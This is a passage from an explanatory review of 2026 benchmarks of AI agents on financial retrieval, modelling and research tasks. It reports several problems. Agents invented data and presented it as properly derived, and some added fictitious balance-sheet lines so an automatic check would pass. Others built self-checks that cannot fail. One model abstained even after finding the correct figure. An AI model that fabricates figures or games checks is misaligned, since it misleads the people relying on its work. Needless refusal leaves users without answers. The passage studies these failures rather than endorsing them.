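Selecting the inputs in a separate step seems to help. Khatuya and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often picked the wrong numbers when given the whole page. They trained a small model to extract the relevant facts first, and GPT-4 then wrote code from those facts alone. Accuracy on FinQA rose to 75%. In a sample of 100 remaining errors, 84 were errors of logic, 9 came from the extraction, and 7 came from mistakes in the reference answers.

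Some of those logical errors are debatable. One question asked for the "variation" in a company's lease obligations, which fell from $148 million to $124 million. The program gave −24, but the reference answer was 24. *FinanceReasoning* suggests that problems like this have lowered many scores. It corrected or clarified 14% of the questions in a test derived from FinQA and changed the grading rules, after which the model DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 61% to 87%. Corrections to 14% of the questions can add at most 14 points, so the new grading must account for much of the 26-point rise.

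The same study found that models can also lack the right formula. Access to a library of 3,133 financial functions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83% to 92%. On the hardest problems, having a second model write the code raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83% to 88%.

*CIFQA* (2026) appears to disagree, since it names "arithmetic hallucination" as the main source of error in financial questions, but it uses the term broadly. Its examples include choosing the wrong interest rate, which is a wrong input, and mishandling leap years and quarter ends, which is faulty logic. Only the accumulated rounding errors it describes are arithmetic in the usual sense. When the researchers gave these tasks to fixed programs, the remaining errors were mainly in extracting figures or sending a question to the wrong tool.

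At the start of 2026, strong models still struggled with arithmetic when they had no tools. In *QuantEval* (2026), GPT-5 scored below 60% on quantitative reasoning, and models often chose the right formula but made mistakes in arithmetic or units. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy on financial spreadsheets fell from about 89% for simple lookups to about 20% for complex aggregations. Both tests predate the leading models of late 2026, which may need less help. An agent with a spreadsheet or calculator avoids most of these errors.

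Some newer systems also check the code. In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026), a model first lists the variables and formulas it needs, then writes a program from that list. If the program crashes, for example because it divides by zero, the model receives the error message and tries again. It also tries again if the result fails a validation check. This works well for broken code, but a program that mistakenly uses last year's revenue still runs and gives a plausible result. QuantEval found the same limit in code for trading strategies, which often ran without errors but did not match human experts' results.

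None of these studies counts invented inputs separately from misread ones, and using code prevents neither. Tarn's 10-Q does not give online sales. If a model has to calculate the online share of revenue, it may write "online_sales = 62", and the interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly and return 31%. But the code shows where the 31% came from, so a reviewer can search the filing for online sales of $62 million and find that the figure isn't there. Without the code, the reviewer would have to consider every way of deriving 31% from the filing.

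## FinRetrieval: web search compared with a structured database

Code calculates only with the figures a model gives it, and in the tests described so far the model had to find those figures in documents. A structured database returns the value itself if the model's query specifies the right company, metric and period. Several firms sell such databases to investors, and some now connect them to AI agents.

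Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, gave AI agents 500 questions, each with a single figure as its answer. They compared agents that could only search the web with agents that could also query a structured database. Both researchers work for Daloopa, which sells the database and supplied the reference answers.

### The questions and the three tools

The researchers sampled figures from 4,649 companies, roughly half of them outside the United States. Daloopa's analysts had collected the figures from company documents, and an OpenAI model turned each one into a question. Some questions concern ordinary accounting items, such as the $472 million that the medical device maker Stryker recorded in 2020 for the amortisation of intangible assets, the yearly charge for using up things like patents. Others are obscure, such as how many cinema systems of one type Imax had in its new backlog at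 the end of 2018 (10).

Agents with the database had web search and three further tools:

1. The first takes a company's name or stock market code and returns the database's identifier for it.
2. The second takes that identifier and some keywords, and returns a list of matching metrics.
3. The third takes the company, a metric and a period, and returns the value.

To answer the Stryker question, an agent would look up the company's identifier, then search its metrics for "amortization". It would choose amortisation within operating expenses from the list and request the value for "2020FY", the label for the full year. The database would return 472 million. The agent doesn't have to read a table, but it still has to choose the right metric and period.

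The second step often determined whether the answer was correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the right metric with its first search on 87% of questions, and it answered 93% of those correctly. When the first search failed, it answered 77% correctly.

### Results for the 14 setups

The researchers tested most models with and without the database, and with and without extended reasoning. Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off completely, so they set it to low for the basic setup. They did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, with web search alone.

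| Model | Reasoning | Web search only | With database | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 23.0% | 88.0% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 64.0% | 86.6% | 22.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 51.2% | 80.2% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | Not tested | 81.8% | – |
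| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | Not tested | 86.0% | – |

The three leading models scored within 1.6 points of each other with the database and reasoning, a difference inside the margin of error, but were up to 51 points apart with web search. A firm choosing between them would therefore have gained far more from adding the database than from switching models.

### Why the largest gap does not measure fabrication

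Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning scored 71 percentage points higher with the database than with web search, compared with gains of 21 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 18 for GPT-5.2. Its 19.8% score with web search doesn't show how often it made up answers, because the scoring also counts abstaining or running out of time after two minutes as a failure.

Kim and Huang report that Claude "gave up" in 55% of cases, meaning that it had found relevant information but kept searching until time ran out, or declined to answer. The rate was 8% for GPT-5.2 and under 1% for Gemini. The paper is unclear about whether these are shares of all questions or only of the failures. Daloopa's summary of the study, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Financial Retrieval*, describes the 55% as a share of Claude's failures. The table shows the figures under both readings for the three setups with web search and reasoning.

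| Model | Correct | Failed | Gave up, if a share of failures | Other failures | Gave up, if a share of all questions | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 401 | 221 | 180 | 275 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 354 | 146 | 12 | 134 | 40 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 346 | 154 | 0 or 1 | 153 or 154 | 0 to 4 | 150 to 154 |

The number of "other failures" is an upper limit on the number of wrong figures, because the group would also include cases where an agent found nothing relevant and said so. On either reading, Claude may have given no more wrong figures than Gemini, although it answered only 99 questions correctly, compared with 346 for Gemini. If all the other failures were wrong figures, the guess rate was between 31% and 45% for Claude, between 73% and 92% for GPT-5.2, and at least 97% for Gemini.

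On the same assumption, however, more than half of the figures Claude did give were wrong, compared with about 30% of Gemini's.

Some of Claude's abstentions were unnecessary. When asked for a forecast of maintenance costs at the aluminium producer Alcoa, it found the correct figure, $10 million, in a search result. It ran five more searches to confirm the figure, then replied that it could not locate the amount.

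The search tool explains part of this caution. According to the paper's main text, Claude's tool returned only short extracts from web pages, while the OpenAI and Google tools could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. According to an appendix, all three tools had this limit, but Daloopa's summary agrees with the main text. A careful analyst who had seen only a short extract would also want to open the document before quoting a figure.

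Kim and Huang attribute 35 points of the gap to models giving up and 36 to the search tool. They do not explain the calculation, and the two causes are hard to separate because a model that cannot open the source is more likely to give up.

### The earlier chatbot test

Daloopa had already run a similar test on consumer chatbots, and its published error counts separate refusals from wrong figures more clearly. In Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, testers typed 500 single-figure questions into each chatbot's web page. They also tested Claude, but no other chatbot, with the database. The figures below are calculated from the published accuracy rates and error counts. Daloopa's text does not give the number of refusals for three chatbots, so the table shows limits for those.

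| Chatbot | Correct | No figure | Wrong figure | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with database | 458 | 1 | 41 | 98% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 321 | at most 17 | at least 162 | at least 90% |
| Grok 4 | 286 | at most 10 | at least 204 | at least 95% |
| Perplexity Finance | 171 | 35 | 294 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 157 | 159 | 184 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | at most 16 | at least 425 | at least 96% |

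The database cut Claude's wrong figures from 184 to 41 and its refusals from 159 to 1. The drop in wrong figures is a real improvement, because answering questions Claude had refused without the database could not have lowered that count. But nearly all the remaining failures were wrong figures rather than refusals, so a user had almost no warning.

Daloopa required an exact match, so some of the answers it marked wrong were harmless. The Brazilian education company YDUQS had adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of 1,458.7 million reais in 2022, and Grok's answer of 1,459 million counted as an error. Daloopa also published scores that allow for small differences. At a tolerance of 1%, Claude's score without the database rises from 31.4% to 67.5%, which Daloopa takes as evidence that many of the misses were rounding errors. But at a tolerance of 10% the score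 reaches 79.2%, which would be impossible if the 159 replies out of 500 that contained no figure all counted as errors. The scores with a tolerance must therefore exclude at least some refusals, and much of the rise may come from that exclusion.

If the chatbots invented figures, most of them are probably in the category Daloopa calls "ambiguous question handling", which accounts for 351 of Gemini's 441 errors. For YDUQS, Gemini gave 1,543.9 million reais and attributed the figure to the company's annual financial statements, while Perplexity gave 1,107 million. Daloopa put both answers in this category without tracing where they came from. They may be real figures for another measure or period, or they may be invented.

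### Fiscal years and other errors that remain

Kim and Huang traced the 46 failures of their best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database and reasoning. Of these, 29 involved the wrong period and 9 the wrong metric, such as gross production instead of net production. One had the wrong plus or minus sign, and 7 had other causes.

The main difficulty is that a company's financial year need not match the calendar year, and companies follow different rules for naming it. The year that ended in January 2023 was fiscal 2022 at Gap and fiscal 2023 at Nvidia. Daloopa's database names a year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the twelve months to March 2023 are "2022FY". When asked for the year ended March 2023, agents requested "2023FY" and received a real figure for the following year. They had understood the question, but the tool's description did not explain the labels.

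Claude answered about 96% of questions correctly for both American and foreign companies whose fiscal year ends in December. For foreign companies, the rate was 79% for those with a September year-end and 65% for those with a March year-end, which is usual in Japan. The March figure comes from only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%.

Kim and Huang conclude that all the models did worse on foreign companies because of naming conventions, not geography. That is probably right for the gap of 3 to 6 points that remained when the models had the database. Daloopa reports that the gap was 8 to 20 points without the database, and the database's labels cannot have caused that. Foreign filings may be harder to find or read on the web.

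Two other conventions caused similar errors. The database stores a forecast under the date the company announced it, not the period it covers. When asked for the low end of the revenue forecast the software company Domo issued in March 2021, agents looked under the quarter being forecast and found $60 million, from a later announcement. The correct figure was $56.5 million. The database also stores some annual totals under the fourth quarter, so a request for the full year does not return them.

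Across all eight setups with the database, Kim and Huang attribute 501 failures to the agents. Of these, 383 involved the wrong period, metric, field or sign, which are mostly misread figures. The remaining 118 include abstentions, miscalculations and failed searches. Even if every one of them were an invented figure, they would make up only about 3% of the 4,000 responses. (The published accuracy scores imply 534 failures in these setups, while the error analysis covers 524, so the counts are slightly uncertain.)

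A few of the errors occurred when agents retrieved the correct figure for a company's half-year and then needlessly adjusted it to fit calendar months. This happened especially with reasoning switched on.

Kim and Huang suggest documenting the period labels or letting the tool accept both naming systems. If this removed all 29 period errors, the best setup would score 96.6%, but they did not test it. The change looks easy, but documentation helps only if the question is clear about the year. The chatbot test included a question about the overseas building backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal year 2022. ChatGPT and Grok answered 14,569 million yen. Daloopa marked this wrong, saying it was the figure for fiscal 2023 and the correct answer was 10,969 million. But Grok had stated that its figure was for the year ended March 2023, which it called FY2022.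 The database would also call that year FY2022, going by Kim and Huang's description, so the two chatbots may have been marked wrong only because of a difference in labels.

Until the labels are clear, someone has to check which period each figure covers. At a 10% error rate, a table with one figure for each of 50 companies would contain about five wrong values, according to Daloopa's summary of the study. The database links each figure to its source document, where a reviewer can check the period.

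### A test built by the seller

Kim and Huang disclose that they work for Daloopa, and they list the single data source as a limitation. They also released the questions, the responses and a record of every tool call. Daloopa still has a large commercial interest in the findings, because the main conclusion is that customers should buy structured data before worrying about which model to use. Daloopa also offers its data within Google's Gemini Enterprise.

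The design favours the database because every question concerns a figure that the database contains, whereas a real user will sometimes ask for one that it lacks. The study therefore does not show whether agents would abstain when a figure is missing. GPT-4o abstained less often on share prices when it had the two previous prices, and a database that holds the quarters on either side of a missing figure could have the same effect.

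The reference answers also come from the database that the agents query, so an agent is marked correct if it copies an incorrect entry and wrong if it finds the correct figure in the filing. Kim and Huang reviewed the failures of the agents with the database and traced 22 to faults in the data, such as mislabelled metrics. They did not check a sample of the answers marked correct, where copied errors would appear. The 90% is therefore a better measure of how well agents use the database than of whether its figures are right.

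Primer, a competitor of Daloopa, has disputed some of the reference answers. Its *From 90% to 100%* (2026) reports that the company's agent correctly answered all 289 questions it tried, after a review of cases where the answers disagreed. It gives three examples of reference answers it considers faulty. For the satellite company Planet Labs, whose year ends in January, Primer argues that the question has the wrong period and that the filing supports a forecast of −$36 million, not −$39 million. The other two concern a currency and the scope of an inventory count. Primer is no more neutral than Daloopa, since it judged the disputes itself. It also left out companies outside Britain, the United States and the European Union, including the Japanese ones whose financial years caused so many problems.

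### Independent evidence on data feeds

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison using a database from one source and reference answers from another, though later studies test parts of it.

Web search has improved since FinRetrieval. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models web search and a tool for opening pages, then checked their answers against data from a professional service that the models could not use. Accuracy ranged from 70.9% to 76.7%. Claude Opus 5 came second with 76.2%, which supports the view that Claude's search tool was a major reason for its 19.8%. The questions were in Chinese and mostly about recent market data, so the scores are not directly comparable with FinRetrieval's. Most of the errors came from using a different definition or period. For example, some agents took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a website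 that gave 1.247%, while the official figure was 1.2439%. The researchers left testing the models with the data service itself to future work.

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 123 harder research tasks, giving them web search, page reading and code. The best of the 15 setups, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72% of the tasks without a fault. The agents had more trouble calculating and presenting answers than finding the data, and a database would not fix those problems.

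*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models connected to a different vendor's data, a feed with 247 tools from Financial Modeling Prep. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 out of 1 for choosing its tools, but only 3.2 out of 5 for using the data it received and 3.3 for the quality of its final answers. The researchers included many questions on which models had failed before, so these scores are lower than an ordinary user would see. They also did not test the models without the feed. Still, the results show that access to the right data is not enough to produce a good answer when a question takes several steps.

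*Structure First, Reason Next* (2026), a study from outside the data industry, compared the same model with and without structured facts. Researchers extracted figures from financial documents and labelled each with its period and metric, which raised a Llama model's accuracy on numerical questions from 52% to 58%. The gain is much smaller than in FinRetrieval, but the task was different. The model already had the text and needed help choosing and combining the numbers, whereas Daloopa's agents had to find a figure on the web.

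Agents that search filings directly also make the kind of error that remained when agents used the database. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) checked the figures in reports by three agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Between 95% and 99% of the figures matched their source or followed correctly from the agent's inputs. But 5% to 15% passed that test and still referred to the wrong company, item, period or unit, or came from the wrong inputs. These made up most of each agent's errors. Asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. One firm in the group held 256 shares, but the whole group held 2,854,645. A program that checked only whether 256 appeared in the filing would have accepted the answer.

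## AI agents doing junior analysts' work: research questions and spreadsheets

Junior analysts at investment banks turn short requests from senior colleagues into spreadsheets and slides. An agent that does this work has to find some figures, calculate others and choose the rest. It also has to decide what to do when a figure is missing. FinRetrieval did not test this because its database contained every answer.

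In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave such requests to agents built on nine models and looked for the step where each failed attempt first went wrong. In 13% of the failures they classified for GPT-5.4, the agent had replaced missing data with made-up figures and presented them as properly derived.

### Requests from a senior banker

Bankers based the test's 100 tasks on jobs they had done at their own firms. A task took the bankers five hours on average and 21 at most. Many tasks require a valuation of a company or a set of slides for a client. A few require a merger model, a spreadsheet that estimates whether buying another company would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share. The agent receives the files a banker would have, and it can run code and query three sources: a market data platform, the SEC's database of filings and a service with company profiles.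 The agent often has to choose the method and the assumptions itself.

Bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, each weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). A separate agent grades the work against these criteria, and the score is the percentage of the total weight that comes from criteria the work passes. This agent agreed with bankers on 88% of criteria, about as often as bankers agreed with each other.

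GPT-5.4 scored highest but failed nearly half the criteria, and only 2% of its outputs met all the critical ones. When 21 bankers reviewed work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they rated none of it ready to send unchanged.

### Tracing a failure to its first mistake

A bad spreadsheet doesn't show why it is bad, so Lau and colleagues examined the record of everything each agent had done. They worked in three stages:

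1. A language model read the record of each failed attempt, picked the earliest step at which the agent did something clearly wrong, and described the mistake.
2. The researchers reviewed groupings of these descriptions and settled on four main categories.
3. A language model assigned each mistake to a category.

The first category covers faulty code and spreadsheet formulas. The second covers errors of reasoning, such as adding expected cost savings to revenue. The third covers giving up on a search for data, and the fourth covers made-up data. The table gives the number of failures in each category, calculated from the paper's percentages. It leaves out a few failures that didn't fit any of the four categories.

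| Model | Failures | Code or formulas | Reasoning | Search | Made-up data | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 | 43 | 13 | 14 | 24 | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 53 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17.7% |
| GLM 5 | 95 | 56 | 19 | 7 | 13 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 41 | 27 | 18 | 13 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 53 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 63 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 11.2% |
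| Qwen 3.5 397B | 99 | 71 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 11.1% |
| Grok 4 | 100 | 71 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 | 47 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 10.5% |

The last column is a share of failures, not of the figures an agent produced. It probably understates how many attempts contained an invented figure, because only the first clear mistake in each attempt counts. If an agent wrote a broken formula and later made up a share price, the failure is counted under code. Grok 4 made its first mistake in code 71 times out of 100, which left fewer attempts in which an invented figure could be the first mistake.

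For the same reason, the ranking is weak evidence of which model invents most. Claude Opus 4.5 stands out, but the differences between the other eight models are small enough to be due to chance. Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, has the lowest share in the table. All nine models are now out of date.

The type of work seems to matter more. In market analysis and investor relations, made-up data accounted for 36% of failures and abandoned searches for another 28%, compared with 11% and 4% in financial modelling. This is consistent with agents inventing figures mainly when they can't find them, but the market analysis result comes from three tasks and about 25 failures.

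### The missing drug trial

The paper's fullest example is a table of competing drugs. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, had to include ASLAN Pharmaceuticals' eblasakimab and add footnotes naming the trials and the filings or press releases behind the data.

The agent tried to open a filing from ASLAN and got an error. It wrote that it still needed a firmer source and was checking whether the company was registered as a foreign issuer, to avoid "leaning only on memory". The agent followed the advice in the error message and requested a list of the available filings, but the tool returned an empty list.

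The agent wrote a program to build the slides and typed specific clinical trial results for eblasakimab into the code, although it had found no data. It could have left the cells blank with a note saying so.

Lau and colleagues call these results fabricated. Given the message about memory, some may have come from the model's training and could be right, but the agent had no document to support them. The researchers note that a banker in a hurry might not check one efficacy figure for a little-known drug.

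The agent searched sensibly and established that it had no source, but it supplied figures instead of abstaining. A better search tool would have helped only if it had covered the missing documents. One plausible reason the agent didn't abstain is that the request called for a complete table, and a row with blanks looks like unfinished work.

In another attempt, which went wrong earlier, the agent was preparing a sheet on a company's bonds and tried to download five filings, but four of the downloads failed. The error message again included a suggestion to list what was available. The agent instead repeated the failed requests, got the same errors and carried on with one document. The researchers count this as an abandoned search. Any figures the agent then made up to fill the gaps would not have appeared in the last column of the table.

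Agents also made figures hard to trace by pasting results into spreadsheets as fixed numbers. Asked for a model of the software company Datadog buying its rival PagerDuty, the GPT-5.4 agent did all the calculations in a Python program and copied only the results into the workbook, which scored 22 out of 100. Bankers reject such a workbook because nothing changes when they alter the purchase price. A formula shows which cells a number depends on, but a pasted 4.7% looks the same whether the agent calculated it, copied it or made it up. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also entered most of the key values in their financial models as fixed numbers.

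### Figures made up to pass a check

A second team saw invented figures in agents' spreadsheets in the same month. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, set 25 financial modelling tasks and had experts grade ten of them by hand, which took more than two and a half hours per task. GPT-5.4 averaged 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 62% and human experts 77%. The agents took under an hour per task on average, and the human experts took 18 hours. The graders judged that six of Opus's ten workbooks would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the humans'.

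The graders occasionally found unsupported values among otherwise valid results. More often, they found forecast balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had put in an implausible figure.

A balance sheet lists a company's assets (what it owns) and how it paid for them, through liabilities (debts) and owners' equity, so the two sides must be equal. Suppose an agent's forecast for Tarn Kettles has assets of $310 million, but liabilities and equity of $298 million. The $12 million difference means the forecast contains a mistake, perhaps a payment that the agent didn't subtract from cash. The agent should find the mistake and correct it. If it instead adds a $12 million line for "other liabilities", the sheet balances, but the mistake remains and the workbook now contains an invented debt.

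In a case like this, the agent makes up a figure even though no data is missing, because its instructions require the two sides of the balance sheet to match. An invented number meets that requirement as well as a correct forecast does, so an automatic test for balance would pass the workbook.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, grading with the experts' detailed criteria, consistently gave agents higher marks than the experts did. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.62 when it had the criteria and 0.20 when it didn't. A spreadsheet test that relies on a language model for grading therefore needs a comparison with human marking, like the one Lau and colleagues carried out.

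### Research questions with essential facts

Vals AI, which evaluates language models, runs a test that is closer to an analyst's research than to spreadsheet work. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model on the first version in 2025, scoring 48.3% at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. The best score on a revised version by June 2026 was 64.4%, from Claude Opus 4.7 (Vals AI, *Finance Agent v1.1*, 2026). The company then moved to a harder set of questions.

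Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 questions about public companies, of which 450 stay private and produce the published scores. One asks for the difference between the home improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's in how many days they hold stock before selling it. The agent has six tools:

- a search of the SEC's filings
- a web search
- a tool for downloading web pages
- a tool for querying the pages it has downloaded
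- a calculator
- a history of share prices

Three language models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer would be useless, and an answer that fails one scores zero. Suppose a question asks for Tarn's adjusted operating margin and why it differs from the reported one. The dealbreaker is the 15% margin, and two lesser checks cover the $6 million charge and the warehouse closure behind it. If the three checks carry equal weight, an answer that gives 15% and the $6 million but leaves out the warehouse gets two thirds of the credit. An answer that gives 12% gets nothing, even if it explains the charge correctly.

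The rule suits financial work, where a sound explanation does not make up for a wrong margin. Vals AI also publishes a stricter score that counts only answers that pass every check, and models across the ranking scored 11 to 13 points lower on it. In June 2026 the leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9% with partial credit, but no model passed every check on more than about 46% of questions.

Scores also depended heavily on the type of question. The best model in each category scored above 70% on reading earnings reports and on general questions about filings, but no model exceeded 23% on building financial models or on analysing the prices paid in past takeovers.

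Scores have risen since. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the ranking with 65.4% in mid-October, according to LLM Reference's tracker, *Finance Agent v2* (2026). Vals AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on its overall index in November, but that index is not limited to finance.

An agent scores zero whether it reports that the margin is unavailable or makes one up, so none of these scores measures how often agents invent figures. Treating both replies the same way rewards guessing, as does the accuracy scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

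Some of the lost points are also debatable. Vals AI publishes an agent's answer to a question about whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay rebates to customers in 2020 or 2025, and if not, in which year it came closer. Insurers owe these rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The agent calculated that the company as a whole spent 86.2% of premiums on care in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, above the 85% minimum in both years. It added that regulators apply the rule to each state and plan separately, and that some of Centene's plans did owe rebates, citing $87.5 million that a subsidiary paid to customers in Missouri in 2025.

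The answer scored 60% because the checks required a statement that Centene owed no rebate in either year. The answer included one for the company as a whole, but also gave figures for its separate plans. If those figures are right, the answer is more accurate than the one the graders wanted. Vals AI says each question has a single, unambiguous answer, but the answer to this one depends on whether the analyst looks at the whole company or its parts.

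### Correct formulas, wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents can build the spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies and plan takeovers. Each spreadsheet would take an expert at least five hours to build. The agent receives a written request and the source files, so it has to search less than in BankerToolBench. In half of the test, it fills in a template, and a program compares the cells with an expert's workbook. In the other half, it builds the spreadsheet from scratch, and graders check the numbers, formulas and presentation separately.

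Claude Fable 5.1 led the first version of the test in October 2026 with 76.7% overall, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In the workbooks it built from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas and 81% of those on presentation, but only 64% of those on numbers. Nearly all the models show this pattern. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if a wrong value in one of them makes the result wrong.

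The table, in millions of dollars, shows how this could happen in a forecast for Tarn's third quarter of 2026. The analyst assumes revenue will grow by 8%, gross margin will stay at 40% and operating expenses will be $60 million. The agent enters these assumptions correctly but takes revenue for the third quarter of 2025 from the wrong column of the filing, and so uses the 2024 figure.

| Cell | Item | Content | Correct value | Agent's value |
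|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Revenue, Q3 2025 | typed in | 200 | 180 |
| B2 | Growth | typed in | 8% | 8% |
| B3 | Forecast revenue | =B1*(1+B2) | 216 | 194.4 |
| B4 | Gross margin | typed in | 40% | 40% |
| B5 | Forecast gross profit | =B3*B4 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| B6 | Operating expenses | typed in | 60 | 60 |
| B7 | Forecast operating profit | =B5-B6 | 26.4 | 17.8 |

All three results are wrong even though their formulas are correct, so a reviewer who clicks through the formulas will find nothing to correct. The percentage error also grows, from 10% too low for revenue to 33% too low for operating profit, because the expenses do not shrink with revenue.

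A single bad input can fail many checks, so the 64% does not mean that a third of the inputs were wrong. It also doesn't show what was wrong with the bad inputs. The results would look just as sound if the agent had made up the revenue figure. Vals AI notes that agents do worst on models of debt-financed takeovers and on valuations based on future cash flows, which are long chains of linked calculations. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on each of these, compared with 87% on summaries of customer data, where a mistake tends not to affect other figures.

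The rates for the three kinds of check probably also leave out failures in which the agent produced no usable workbook. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, passed 69% of the checks on numbers, more than Fable 5.1, and 87% and 81% of the other two kinds. Yet its overall score for workbooks built from scratch was 53.5%, which is lower than any average of those three rates could be.

### What the strongest agents still get wrong

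The most detailed account of these errors comes from a test called MBABench-2.0. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on 101 tasks, the hardest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. Each task starts with a workbook containing instructions, assumptions, data and a set of questions. To pass, the agent must answer every question correctly and break very few of 128 other rules, such as those on clear labels and reusable formulas.

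The top agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Passing also required meeting other strict rules, so this figure understates how often agents calculate correctly. Judged on numbers alone, the best agent got every answer right on 59% of tasks of medium or greater difficulty and 45% of the hardest.

Poeltl and colleagues sorted the attempts with wrong answers by cause:

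| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing gross profit with a budget figure that leaves out part of the income |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow beyond 100% |

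"Misreading" here covers more than misread figures. The agent that paid staff twice had the right salary but used it wrongly, so the result is a miscalculated figure. Some cases do involve misread figures. In one task, seven agents were asked how much cash had come in from shareholders and gave the total balance of shareholders' capital, $933.6 million, when the answer was $26.4 million.

The 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models got fewer tasks wrong than the eight built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures, and mistakes in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. For the other eight agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. According to the paper, stronger agents make far fewer technical mistakes but no fewer errors of reading and judgment.

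Invented figures are not among the five causes, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the starting workbook supplies the data. An agent that already has the salary does not need to invent one. Agents had many more opportunities to invent figures in BankerToolBench, where they had to find the data in outside sources.

Agents often added checks to their own workbooks, but many of these could not fail. In one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. In another, Grok 4.6 built a warning light that counted cells reading "FAIL" but ignored cells showing an error, so it displayed "OK" when the checks were broken. Dozens of workbooks had a similar fault.

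### When two analysts disagree

All these tests compare an agent's work with an expert's workbook or list of criteria. This is reasonable for last year's revenue, but the expert's figure for next year's growth is an assumption, and another competent analyst might choose a different one. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by grading professionals as if they were agents.

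Researchers collected valuation workbooks for 65 companies that at least two analysts had modelled independently. For each pair of workbooks, they treated one as the answer key and marked the other against it on up to nine quantities. The median score was 0.33, so the typical pair of analysts agreed on a third of the quantities. Pairs built from the same year's accounts scored no higher. When the tolerance for a match was made four times as wide on every quantity, a third of the pairs still scored below 0.70.

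| Quantity | Share of pairs that agree | With three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Long-term growth | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate | 13% | 56% |

The discount rate sets how much less an investor should pay for cash that arrives in later years. Small differences in it have large effects. Suppose Tarn will produce $60 million in cash next year, and that this amount will then grow by 3% a year for ever. The company's value is

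60 / (discount rate − 0.03).

The discount rates that two analysts used for the same company differed by a median of 1.47 percentage points. At a rate of 9%, Tarn is worth $1,000 million, and at 10.47% it is worth $803 million. If one analyst used the lower rate and another the higher, a test with the first analyst's workbook as its answer key would mark the second analyst's valuation wrong, although neither had made a mistake.

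Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement falls steadily as quantities depend more on judgment. The table supports this only in part, because the order also depends on the tolerances. Analysts had to match within half a percentage point on the discount rate, which is strict. With three times the tolerance, they agreed on the discount rate more often than on long-term growth. The comparison also can't separate reasonable differences between analysts from professional errors, such as getting a company's tax rate wrong.

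Still, the objection applies to every score in this section that rests on a forecast or valuation. An agent that values Tarn at $803 million when the expert's figure is $1,000 million may have invented its discount rate, calculated it badly or made a defensible choice. A reader can't tell which from the valuation alone.

### Telling an assumption from an invention

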